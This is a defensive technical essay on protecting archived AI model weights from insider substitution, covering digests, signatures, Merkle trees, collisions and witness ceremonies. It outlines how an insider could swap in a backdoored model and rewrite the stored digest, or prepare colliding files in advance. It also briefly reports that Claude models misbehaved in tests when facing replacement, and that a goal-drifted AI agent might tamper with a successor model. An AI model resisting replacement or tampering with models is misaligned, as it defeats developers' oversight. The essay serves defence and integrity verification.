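# Anchoring reference hashes of AI model weights beyond the reach of insiders

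## Why a checksum stored with the weights does not stop an insider

Anchoring a reference hash means recording a short fingerprint of a file where the people who control the file cannot secretly alter the fingerprint. Here, the files hold the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights, code and configuration together define the model. Developers keep the weights of models they no longer offer, partly for research and partly because some have publicly promised to. Years later, somebody may want to check whether the archived file is still the original. They can use the fingerprint to do this, provided nobody with a reason to swap the file could also swap the fingerprint.

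### Weights, hash functions and digests

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights set how much each piece of data influences the next step of the calculation, as the lawyer Lisa Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Training adjusts the weights gradually to reduce the model's errors. A large model's weight files can run to terabytes, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. Two sets of weights may both look like noise even though one behaves differently in a rare situation that its maker chose.

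Engineers check a weights file with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length called the digest. The common SHA-256 function produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A sound hash function also makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same digest. People often call the digest a "checksum", though that word also covers simpler codes that catch only accidental errors.

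When a developer archives a weights file W, they compute its digest d = H(W) with a hash function H and store d. Anyone who later reads a file W′ from the archive computes H(W′) and compares it with d. If they match, W′ is identical to W, bit for bit. Otherwise something has changed, but the comparison can't show whether an attacker or a failing disk caused it.

### The rewriting attack

All this takes for granted that d is still the original digest. In many archives it sits in the same storage system as the weights, or in a database that the same people administer. An insider, meaning anyone with authorized control over the archive from a single administrator up to the company's leadership, can then proceed as follows:

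1. Prepare a substitute file W\*, for instance a version of the model with a hidden behavior trained into it.
2. Overwrite W with W\*.
3. Compute the substitute's digest, d\* = H(W\*).
4. Overwrite d with d\* wherever the archive keeps it, backups included.

Every later check reads the altered weights W\*, computes H(W\*), and finds that it matches the stored digest d\*. A stronger hash function would not help, because the insider did not need to break the existing one. The check still catches disk errors and intruders who change the weights without updating the digest, but it can no longer show whether the weights are the originals. Someone who steals an administrator's credentials can make the same substitution.

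An attack on Linux Mint, a free operating system, followed this pattern. On 20 February 2016, intruders entered the project's website through its blogging software and changed the download links for one edition to point to a copy with a backdoor. The site also listed a digest for each download, made with MD5, an older hash function. Answering a reader's question under Linux Mint's announcement, the project's leader, Clement Lefebvre, said the attack had affected "the MD5 and the links". An independent report, bit-tech's *Linux Mint ISOs infected in WordPress attack*, also states that the attacker replaced the listed digests to allay suspicion. A user who checked the download against the false digest on the website would have found a match. Hundreds of people downloaded the backdoored version that day, according to CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain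 attacks.

People discovered the fraud within hours because copies of the digests existed in many places besides the website. The true digest of the 64-bit version begins with e71a2aad and that of the hacked version with 7d590864, so a single comparison with the right value was enough to tell them apart. Lefebvre credited the quick alarm to people who had found contradicting MD5s. When another reader asked how anyone could trust the digests in the announcement itself, he pointed to a mirror server that also held them. He told readers who wanted an encrypted connection to the site that it would not have helped here, because the server would have sent the same false information over the secure connection.

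Micah Lee concluded in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* that anyone who can change a download link can also change the checksum beside it, whichever hash function the site uses. The problem is worse for an AI archive, because an insider already has access and the digest of a closed model may exist only in one company database. The Linux Mint intruders had to break in first, and volunteers had already copied the public file to servers around the world.

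### Why a signature does not help

Lee's remedy was a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the private key and a digest, and anyone with the public key can verify that this key signed this digest. Linux Mint did sign its digests, although Lee noted that the download page didn't tell users how to check them. The intruders had taken over the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys, as CNCF records, so they could post a false digest but not sign it.

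A signature does not stop an insider who can use the signing key. Suppose the archive stores the weights W, their digest d and a signature s on d. The insider swaps the weights file, signs the new file's digest d\* with the key, and stores d\* and the new signature s\* in place of d and s. Verification correctly succeeds because the company's key did sign d\*. The signature does not establish when the signing happened, since the signer can write any date into the signed statement, and it does not rule out an earlier signature by the same key on a different digest.

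Companies often keep signing keys in hardware that prevents copying, but the device will still sign whatever an authorized user submits. Requiring two people to approve each signature is better, because a lone administrator then needs an accomplice, but it does little against an executive who can give orders to both approvers.

Signatures are much more useful once somebody outside the company has kept an old one. If the same key has signed two different digests for what is supposedly one archived file, the company has to explain the discrepancy, and it cannot easily claim that the outsider invented the earlier digest. But detecting the insider then depends on the outsider's copy, because without it the only signature to check is s\*, which looks valid.

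### Anchors, and the period they protect

An anchor is a record of the digest that the archive's insiders cannot change unnoticed. The record can be physically alterable, as long as altering it would leave a trace that others will see. Whether a record is an anchor also depends on who counts as an insider. A copy of the digest in the legal department's safe may well be an anchor against a storage administrator, but not against the chief executive, who can ask for the safe to be opened. Four kinds of anchor protect against a wider range of insiders: witnesses who take part in the archiving and keep or sign the digest, publication in independent venues, linked timestamping (which dates a record by hashing it into later ones), and append-only logs held by separate organizations.

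None of them covers the whole life of a file, which has three periods: before its digest is computed, between computing and anchoring the digest, and after the digest is anchored.

An insider can swap the weights before they are hashed, so that the archive computes a correct digest of the wrong file. The 2026 post *Proof of retention*, which argues for letting outsiders check that AI companies keep their old models, gives an extreme example in which a company could register a file of zeros, preserve it, and pass every check for the next thirty years. To confirm that the digest matches the real model, someone has to examine the model at the start, and the post assigns that job to a third-party auditor.

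Until a digest is anchored, no outsider has seen it, so an insider can still change the weights and replace the digest to match. This gap may last only seconds if software sends the digest out immediately, but it may also last years. If a company hashed a model in 2024 and anchors the digest in 2027, it gains protection only from 2027 onward. The anchor shows that the digest existed by then, but outsiders have only the company's word that the weights and digest weren't changed before that.

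After the digest is anchored, a substitute file no longer matches the outside record, and an insider cannot hide that by rewriting the archive's own copy of the digest. This protection begins only at anchoring, so a developer has good reason to keep the interval before it short. Someone still has to compare the file with the anchored digest, because a check against the archive's copy will pass if the insider has rewritten that copy.

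Anchoring also detects changes without preventing or reversing them. An administrator can still overwrite the file. A mismatch does not show who changed the file, or even that anyone did, since a damaged disk produces the same result. Restoring the weights requires a second, intact copy. The Linux Mint intruders changed the links on the website but left the mirror servers alone, so the genuine files could still be downloaded. If several copies survive and differ, the anchored digest can show which one is the original.

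### Promises to preserve, and who might break them

The question has become practical because at least one large developer has promised to keep its old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include that some of its Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, that some users are attached to particular models, and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The reason it calls most speculative is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. The company also wants to be able to make past models available again.

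Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, so people who know it well might notice if it began to act strangely. Anthropic has not committed to do the same for every model, and once a model is out of service, outsiders can't observe its behavior and only the file remains.

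Anthropic attached no digest or outside check to its pledge to preserve model weights. *Proof of retention* points out that a company could delete a retired model without anyone knowing. A company could also replace the model undetected. The post proposes that the company regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds a file matching a registered fingerprint. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the post estimates that thirty years of redundant storage for a multi-terabyte model would cost about $10,000, well under 0.1% of what the model cost to train. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the promise ends with the company and suggested a commitment to let others take over the burden. A successor would then need some way to tell whether the terabytes of numbers it received from a failing firm were the right ones.

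In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) single out the model swap attack as a real danger. In this attack, an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and then puts it in place of the legitimate weights. They give most other direct tampering with weights a lower priority because it is easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model measurably worse than the checkpoints saved during its training. A competently poisoned substitute need not show either sign. To guard against swaps, they recommend checksums, along with signed checkpoints and a provenance check at each stage of development.

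Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker. They rank nation-states as the most likely and insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, with some overlap where a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. The fourth is an AI agent whose goals have drifted from its developer's and which might tamper with a successor model. Among insiders, engineers have hands-on access to weights, while senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums and signed checkpoints, which stop a foreign hacker who lacks the key, and probably most engineers. These measures do not stop an executive with such powers unless a copy of the digest is kept somewhere outside that executive's authority.

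The report mainly covers models in development and use, and no swap of an archived model is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because every check on the archive would still pass after a successful swap.

### Legal duties and current practice

Lawmakers have begun to require protection against tampering, without specifying how. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects "unreleased" weights against "unauthorized modification" or transfer by people "internal or external" to the company. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty and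 a yearly audit by an independent third party start a year later. California's SB 53 has the same item on weights, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the core requirements of Illinois, California and New York substantially the same.

The words "internal or external" bring insiders within the scope of the duty. How far the duty reaches is less clear, because the Act does not define "unreleased". On a natural reading, the weights of a closed model stay unreleased even after millions of people have used the model online, so an archived copy would fall under the duty. The word "unauthorized" fits an administrator who acts alone far better than leaders who can authorize the change themselves. The duty to report incidents will seldom help, since unauthorized modification of weights counts as a critical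 safety incident in Illinois only if it results in death or bodily injury. The provisions on weights do not call for a digest, let alone an anchored one, so an auditor may examine the company's practices in detail and still have nothing from outside the company to compare the file with.

A short search in late 2026 found no developer that publishes digests of its closed weights, though this does not prove that none does. *Safety cases we can check together*, a proposal for making claims about AI safety checkable, is consistent with this finding. It says that today's frontier models lack the kind of build identity that is normal for operating systems, so "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow might be different models. With open weights, by contrast, anyone who downloads them can compute the digest and keep it.

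Apple has come closest with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its cloud AI features. At the launch in 2024, it promised to publish the software images of every production build and list them in an append-only log (quoted by Simon Willison, 2024). In 2026, when it extended the service to Google's data centers, it renewed the promise to publish all binaries (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Those promises concern software, and it is unclear whether the log also covers the model's weights. The model is not openly accessible, so Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*) had to reverse-engineer a way to send it their own questions. They concluded that the same model had answered in all their experiments from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new one in January.

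## What exactly the digest commits to

A developer who archives a model must decide which files to hash, because an anchored digest protects only the bytes that went into it.

### One model, many files

A large model's weights are usually split into dozens of files, called shards, partly because hosting services cap file size. Hugging Face, a popular host of open models, recommends files of about 20 GB and rejects any above 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The weights are accompanied by a configuration file, which gives the number and arrangement of the layers; a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and assigns each a number; and the code that runs the computation.

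An insider can change the model through any of these without touching the weights. If they swap two entries in the tokenizer, the model receives the number for one word where the user typed another. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) mentions backdoors that an attacker plants in the model's architecture alone, for example by editing the file that defines it. Google (2025) adds that some formats for saved models let an attacker hide a program in the file that runs when someone loads the model.

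Signing each file separately does not help much because, as Red Hat points out, people can then combine signed files that were never meant to go together. An insider could pair the right weights with the configuration of an earlier release, and every file would pass its own check. The usual solution is a manifest that lists every file's path and digest, with a single digest of the whole list representing the model.

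A current format for such lists is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of files with their hashes and one signature over the entire list. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the weights. Nvidia has shipped such a signature with every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). To verify a model, the software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. When Red Hat tried this on a small open model from IBM, verification succeeded at first, then failed after the tester deleted the configuration file.

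For an archive, the manifest matters more than the signature, because an insider may hold the signing key. The manifest's digest therefore has to reach an outside record.

A manifest may still omit some files. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation of the open-source project behind the OMS software, explains that the software skips files belonging to the version-control system Git by default and lets its user exclude any other path. An insider can later change excluded files without affecting the digest, so outsiders should see the list of exclusions too. A checker must also reject files that the manifest does not list, because otherwise an insider could add a script that the loading software picks up automatically. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, tells users to make sure, before running the check, that they have not added, removed or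 modified any file.

The code is easy to miss because it is often stored outside the model's folder, in a general library used for many models. Before hashing, an archivist can copy the code into the folder and add a record of the exact software versions.

The digest also depends on how the weights are stored and hashed. Saving the same numbers in another file format changes the digest, as does reordering the lines of the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends converting the manifest to a canonical form, a single fixed way of writing it, before signing it. The manifest or a public specification should also record the hash function, shard size, order and exclusions. Without these details, someone checking the weights in 2050 could have the right files and the right reference digest but still get a mismatch.

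### Merkle trees

A function such as SHA-256 works through a file from start to end, which is slow for terabytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues cut large files into chunks of 1 GB, hash the chunks in parallel, and then hash the list of results. For chunks C1 to Cn, the digest is H(H(C1) ‖ … ‖ H(Cn)), where ‖ means joining strings end to end. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, they hashed the 2,276 GB of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, in about 32 minutes. Signing added less than a second. This is fast enough for a developer to do when archiving the weights and again at every check.

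A Merkle tree takes the same idea further by hashing in pairs. With four weight shards, W1 to W4, it looks like this:

```
                root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
               /                   \
     h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)        h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
       /         \             /         \
  h1 = H(W1)  h2 = H(W2)  h3 = H(W3)  h4 = H(W4)
```

The bottom row contains the leaf hashes, and the value at the top is the root. In practice, designers put one marker byte in front of each leaf and a different one in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a shard. For a whole model, the configuration, tokenizer and code also become leaves. Each leaf should include the file's path, or an insider could swap the names of two files without changing the root.

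If one byte of W3 changes, so do h3, h34 and the root, but h1, h2, h4 and h12 stay the same. A checker who kept the intermediate values can walk down from the root, find that the fault is in W3, and fetch only that shard from a backup.

The tree also lets someone check W3 alone, given two hashes, h4 and h12. They compute h3 from W3, then h34, then the root, and compare the result with the anchored root. For 2,276 shards, the checker needs at most twelve such hashes, or 384 bytes, where the flat list would require about 73 KB. The saving hardly matters at this size, but it matters a great deal in a transparency log with billions of entries, where the same kind of tree can also prove that entries have only been added.

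Spot checks of single shards can reveal widespread damage but are unlikely to catch a careful insider. If the insider altered one shard out of 2,276, testing 23 shards at random has about a 1% chance of finding it, so ruling out a swap requires reading every shard.

### Hashing the decrypted files

Archives of closed models normally store the weights encrypted, so the developer has to choose whether to hash the encrypted or the decrypted files. Encrypting the same weights under a new key produces entirely different bytes. If the anchored digest covers the encrypted files, it will no longer match once an administrator re-encrypts the archive, and outsiders will have only the administrator's word that the new files contain the old weights. A digest of the decrypted files still matches after any number of re-encryptions.

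Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Some of that work may only replace the keys that protect other keys, leaving the stored files unchanged. Still, anyone keeping an archive for decades should expect to re-encrypt everything at some point.

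A digest of an encrypted file may not determine which weights are inside. With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a person who chooses the keys can build one encrypted file that decrypts without an error under two keys, giving a different file with each. A second digest, taken of the encrypted files, is still worth keeping because a storage company without the key can use it to check for damage.

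### Finding a second file with the same digest

Once the digest is anchored, an insider who wants to swap the weights unnoticed needs a different file with the same digest. How hard it is to produce one depends on when they begin.

An insider who arrives after the anchoring faces a fixed file A and must find a second preimage, a different file B with H(B) = H(A). With an ideal 256-bit hash function, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the search takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. For SHA-256, the search is somewhat easier when the file is long. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the exponent as 256 minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. Llama-3.1-405B, treated as one file, has about 2³⁵ blocks, so the search would take about 2²²¹ attempts, which is still infeasible.

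An insider who prepares the file before anyone hashes it has more freedom, because they choose both A and B. They need only a collision, meaning any two different files with the same digest. Among k files there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a collision becomes likely at around 2¹²⁸ files. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Build a harmless version A and a backdoored version B with H(A) = H(B).
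2. Let an auditor test A and a witness record its digest.
3. Replace A with B in the archive.

Every later check passes, including a comparison with the anchored digest, because both files hash to the same digest. More witnesses would not help, since they would all have recorded the same value.

Nobody can find a SHA-256 collision today. At 10²¹ hashes per second, roughly the combined pace of the world's Bitcoin miners, 2¹²⁸ hashes would take about eleven billion years. But researchers could find a shortcut, and shortcuts to collisions have come much earlier than shortcuts to second preimages. The table compares SHA-256 with two older functions. The collision column gives the work needed to make two files collide when the attacker has chosen both in advance, apart from a short added block. The last column applies NIST's formula to a single file of 2.3 TB.

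| Hash function | Collision | Second preimage |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 | about 2³⁹ | about 2⁹³ |
| SHA-1 | about 2⁶³ | about 2¹²⁵ |
| SHA-256 | about 2¹²⁸ | about 2²²¹ |

An ordinary computer can manage 2³⁹ steps, and a well-funded team can manage 2⁶³. Researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. MD5 digests still exposed the Linux Mint fraud twelve years later, because the intruders needed a different file with the same digest as an existing one, and nobody has a practical way to produce that even for MD5. A Linux Mint developer who planned the fraud before the release could have prepared two colliding versions and published a digest that matched both. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, more than three years before anyone showed a collision.

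A collision is unusually easy to hide in model weights. The known methods for MD5 and SHA-1 add some hundreds of bytes to each file, and the attacker cannot choose those bytes freely, so they look random. A reader might well notice them in a contract or in source code, but everything in a weights file looks random. The insider can also put the extra bytes where the model never reads them, such as the entries for unused tokens. Version A has no flaws for an auditor's tests to find.

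*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) calls for collision-free hash functions. It also mentions a slightly weaker requirement, that it be hard for an attacker to find a match for a given string under a randomly chosen hash function. A witness can use this idea to guard against collisions that an insider prepared in advance. Once the insider can no longer alter the files, the witness picks a random string, and the software prepends it to every shard before hashing. The prepared collisions will then almost certainly fail, because the insider could not have known the string.

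Choosing a hash function with a wide security margin is simpler. SHA-512 raises the work of finding a collision to 2²⁵⁶ operations. The archive can also record two digests from functions of different design, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256, so that an insider needs a single pair of files that collides under both. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that reading the disk takes most of the running time, and they expect other hash functions to perform about as well. Over decades, the archive will have to replace a weakening function before it fails.

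The signature on a manifest may fail sooner than the hash. Sigstore's default signatures use the elliptic curve P-256. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) took a warning from the US National Security Agency to mean that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". SHA-256 does not use elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right, someone without the company's key may become able to sign a false manifest, but its digest would still differ from the anchored one.

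### What a public digest gives away

Haber and Stornetta suggested sending a time-stamping service only the hash of a document, which they thought solved the privacy problem. A digest also keeps the contents of model weights private, since nobody can work back from it to terabytes of unknown numbers. But a public digest lets anyone check whether a file they already have is an exact copy of the weights. A thief can prove to a buyer that a stolen copy is complete and genuine by letting the buyer hash it, and the company can no longer plausibly deny the theft.

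How much this helps the thief depends on the model. While a model is in public service, a buyer can compare the copy's answers with the official ones and get good evidence that it is genuine without any digest. If the company never released the model, or retired it years ago, there may be nothing to compare with, and the digest helps much more. The digest also helps the developer somewhat. The Coalition for Secure AI lists detecting unauthorized distribution as an advantage of signing, and a hosting service could check its uploads for known digests, but a thief can evade that check by changing one bit.

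Publishing the whole manifest reveals more than publishing its digest. The number of 1 GB shards shows roughly how large the model is, which companies often keep secret. A configuration file is short and fairly predictable, so an outsider can hash likely combinations of layer counts and widths and look for a match. If two manifests list the same tokenizer digest, the two models use the same tokenizer. Publishing only the root prevents most of these leaks, though a Merkle proof for one shard still discloses the hashes of its neighbors. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that structures of this kind typically do not hide their contents.

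A salted commitment also takes away the thief's test. The developer picks a random 256-bit string r, the salt, and publishes

C = H(r, root)

in place of the root. The comma stands for a fixed layout of the two values, so that nobody can later claim that r ended somewhere else. To open the commitment, the developer gives r to a checker, who computes the root from the files, then computes H(r, root), and compares the result with C.

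A thief who has every file but not the salt r cannot compute C, and so cannot use the public value to prove to a buyer that the files are genuine. The insider is still bound to the original root, because opening C with a different one would require a collision in H. The salt does not protect against collisions in the hashes below the root, so if versions A and B have the same root, C matches both.

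The drawback is that r can get lost. Without it, nobody can check the weights against C, even if the files are intact, because guessing 256 random bits is infeasible. An insider who has swapped the weights has a reason to lose r, so the archive's rules should count a failure to open the commitment as a failed check. Haber and Stornetta had a similar rule, under which a time stamp becomes invalid if nobody can produce the matching document.

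It is safer to give r to outside parties at the start. On its own, r reveals nothing about the weights, so the main risk is that a holder passes it to someone who has stolen the weights. The developer can reduce that risk by splitting r among five holders so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. The worst place for the only copy of r is next to the weights, where a thief can take both and an insider can delete it. Each opening also reduces secrecy, because a checker who has learned r can confirm stolen copies from then on.

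### Identical bits and trustworthy models

A model can match its digest and still be untrustworthy, because a backdoor already in the weights when they were hashed will pass every check. Meiklejohn and colleagues make this point about signatures, which give users no information about what a model does or how its makers produced it. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

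A digest can tie other evidence to particular files. The Coalition proposes signed claims that name a model by its digest and state, for example, its score on a given test. A researcher in 2046 whose copy has the same root would then know that safety tests from 2026 concern exactly these files, and could rerun the tests. The Coalition also advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between.

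## Witnesses at the time of archiving

A developer can put the digest beyond insiders' reach by having an outsider, the archival witness, present when it archives the weights. The witness keeps or signs the digest. How much the signature proves years later depends on where the witness got the digest.

### Hearing a digest or recomputing it

Suppose an administrator hashes the files and reads out the 64-character digest, and a notary writes it down and signs the page. The notary can later prove that the company named this digest on that day, but the notary never saw the files. An insider with a backdoored version W\* could let an auditor test the genuine weights W, but read out the digest of W\*. If the insider put W\* into the archive a month later, it would pass every check against the notary's record.

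A witness who recomputes the digest from the stored files would notice the mismatch, because the archive still holds W on that day and the announced digest belongs to W\*. But the witness has to use their own program and computer. In *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, Appel and Greenhalgh point out that someone who can corrupt a voting machine's vote-counting software can probably also corrupt the tool that reports its hash, so that the tool reports whatever hash the officials expect.

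Hash checks on voting machines have also gone wrong without an attacker. In August 2020, Brian Mechler examined a voting system from the vendor ES&S for the state of Texas. He forgot to load the file of trusted hashes, and the vendor's script still reported that the machine's software matched them (Mechler, 2020, *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*). For the computers that manage elections, the vendor's procedure took "golden" hashes right after the first installation and compared later hashes only with those, so it could not have caught a wrong version installed at the start. Mechler also learned that ES&S staff had run the checks in place of their customers, which he called a conflict of interest at best.

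Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that ES&S denied this last point. It also reports that some machines had failed the check and that ES&S told county officials to ignore the failures, because the only difference was a small image file with an old copyright date. Federal testing laboratories later agreed that the difference was harmless. The state objected that a county cannot tell an expected mismatch from a malicious one, and an insider would now know exactly which file to tamper with.

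Texas has since moved the reference values and the checking away from the vendor. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a set of training slides for county officials, an independent laboratory generates the trusted hashes, federal and state authorities keep them, and the counties must run the comparison themselves. The vendor still writes the procedure, so a bug like the one Mechler found could return. A witness to an AI archive should therefore use a program that the developer did not write, and should first confirm that it does not report a match when a file has one changed byte or when the reference digest is missing.

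### A ceremony, step by step

The best-documented precedent for an archiving ceremony comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers verify the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds that key and uses it every three months to sign a set of keys from Verisign, the company that maintains the system's root.

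CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), written by a Verisign engineer, describes the ceremony. Staff of both organizations attend, along with external auditors, occasional guests, and trusted representatives of the internet community. Activating the root key normally takes the credentials of three of seven such representatives, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes*. The staff take the signing device and a laptop out of safes and start the laptop from a read-only DVD.

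Verisign sends the file of keys to ICANN a month or two in advance. At the ceremony, ICANN's laptop computes the file's SHA-256 digest and shows it as 32 words, beginning "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". Words of two and three syllables alternate, so listeners notice if the reader skips one. A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent. The others compare what they hear with the screen, and the administrator lets the program sign only if everything matches. By then, each organization has vouched for the digest from its own records, and neither could have substituted another file on its own.

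The laptop could also be compromised, so participants check it. Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit, has run its own ceremonies of this kind. In its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), the administrator reads the boot disc's digest aloud, four digits at a time, and an external witness writes down all 64. Others may compare it with the value from the first ceremony. Under Packet Clearing House's ground rules, the administrator reads each step aloud before doing it, and a witness records the time and initials the script. Anyone who sees a problem should interrupt at once, and the witness notes significant deviations on an exception form. In the *DNSSEC Key Ceremony 10 Script* (2014), also from Packet Clearing House, participants identify themselves on arrival but sign only at the end, when they know what they are signing for.

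Deviations from the script are common even among experienced people. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a community representative for the root key wrote that a recent ceremony was the first in two years without an exception. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) announces the root ceremony as a public event with a live broadcast, so outsiders can look into such exceptions. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the logs, and the laptop's operating system with its digest.

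A ceremony for model weights can borrow most of this, but the weights are secret, they run to terabytes, and only the developer has them. It could go as follows:

1. In advance, the developer sends the witnesses the script, the list of files and exclusions, the shard size and the name of the hash function. Each witness prepares a computer and tests its hashing program.
2. On the day, the archive's operator, an administrator who reads the script, an auditor who knows the model, and witnesses from at least two outside organizations identify themselves in front of a camera.
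3. The operator reads the files back from the archive itself, decrypts them onto a separate disk array, and locks the array against writing.
4. The developer's machine and each witness's machine hash every file and compute the root. A machine that reads 500 MB per second needs about 76 minutes for a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B.
5. Each witness's machine compares the results. The administrator also reads the root aloud for the recording.
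6. The auditor runs the model from the locked disks and compares its answers with earlier tests.
7. The witnesses sign a statement and send the digest to an outside record the same day.

To guard against prepared collisions, one of the witnesses can draw a random string after step 3, and the machines can compute a second root with it. The plain root is still necessary because it is the one people can compare with a digest from another occasion.

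The statement should claim only what the witness saw. A careful version might read: "On 12 March 2027, I ran the program named below on my own computer, over 2,290 files that the company presented as model M. The result was this root. I did not test what the model does." The auditor signs a separate statement about the model's behavior that names the same root. If a witness certified "the weights of model M", a reader in 2050 could not tell whether the witness had tested the model or taken the company's word for it.

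Each witness leaves with the root, the manifest's digest, their own machine's log and a copy of everyone's signatures, so that a single surviving witness can produce the whole record. If the developer publishes a salted commitment, the witnesses can also take shares of the salt, but they take no weights in either case.

### Comparing digests by eye

The Linux Mint fraud was easy to see once someone had the true digest, because the false one began differently. An insider can make a substitution harder to spot by repeatedly changing unimportant bits of the substitute weights until their digest begins with the same ten characters as the original's. This takes about 2⁴⁰ attempts, which one graphics card can manage.

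Many people would accept a hash that matches the correct one only at its beginning and end. In *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification*, Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues (2020) asked 40 students in Lausanne to download four programs, compute their SHA-256 hashes and compare them with those on the websites. For the third program, the researchers had changed the middle 44 of the hash's 64 characters. Fifteen participants (38%) missed the change, even though they had been told to compare the hashes. Eye tracking showed that participants looked most at the beginning of the string and less and less towards the end. The twelve who already knew about checksums did not do significantly better, although that is a small group.

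Longer strings make this worse. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), 162 online workers each compared 20 pairs of numbers. Twelve pairs were identical, four were entirely different, and four differed only in one group of five digits near the middle. The participants wrongly accepted these near-matches 13.2% of the time with 20 digits, 30.9% with 40, and 43.5% with 60. At 60 digits, 31% of them missed all four near-matches. They rejected at most 2.7% of identical pairs. A SHA-256 digest written as a decimal number has up to 78 digits, more than the study tested.

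Results vary a good deal between experiments. The same paper cites a miss rate of 6.3% for 34-digit numbers in an earlier study by Dechand and colleagues, and suggests that those participants were unusually attentive. None of the participants in these experiments had much at stake, and a witness in front of three cameras would presumably try harder. But even a 6% miss rate is too high, because a witness who misses a near-match signs for the wrong file.

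Reading aloud does not solve the problem. In *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints*, Livsey, Petrie and colleagues (2021) had 62 people compare sequences of five words, 20 times on screen and 20 times with one sequence spoken. Participants raised significantly more false alarms when they listened. The study found no significant difference in missed attacks, but each condition included only two attacks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a ceremony, a false alarm means a minute of rereading. Having several listeners helps, but less than one might hope, because people tend to neglect the same part of the string.

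Software should therefore decide whether the hashes match, and the reading can serve the recording. The comparison is trivial to automate, and the Texas slides do it with one spreadsheet formula that prints "Match" or "No Match". The slides also give the length of a SHA-256 hash as 32 characters, when it is 64, as in their own example. An official who relied on that figure might check only half the string, while the formula compares all of it.

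### The risk of letting witnesses near the weights

To recompute the digest, a witness has to pass every decrypted byte of the weights through a computer that the developer does not control. This requires much more access than most outside testing, which needs only the model's answers. A dishonest witness could try to steal a copy of the weights, or the witness's computer could introduce malware into the archive.

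The developer can limit both risks because the only useful result is a short digest, which can leave the room on a sheet of paper. The machine needs no network connection, and the disks are read-only. Afterwards, the developer keeps the witness's machine and destroys it on camera. ICANN did something similar in August 2026, when it destroyed two old signing devices and IANA published the certificate.

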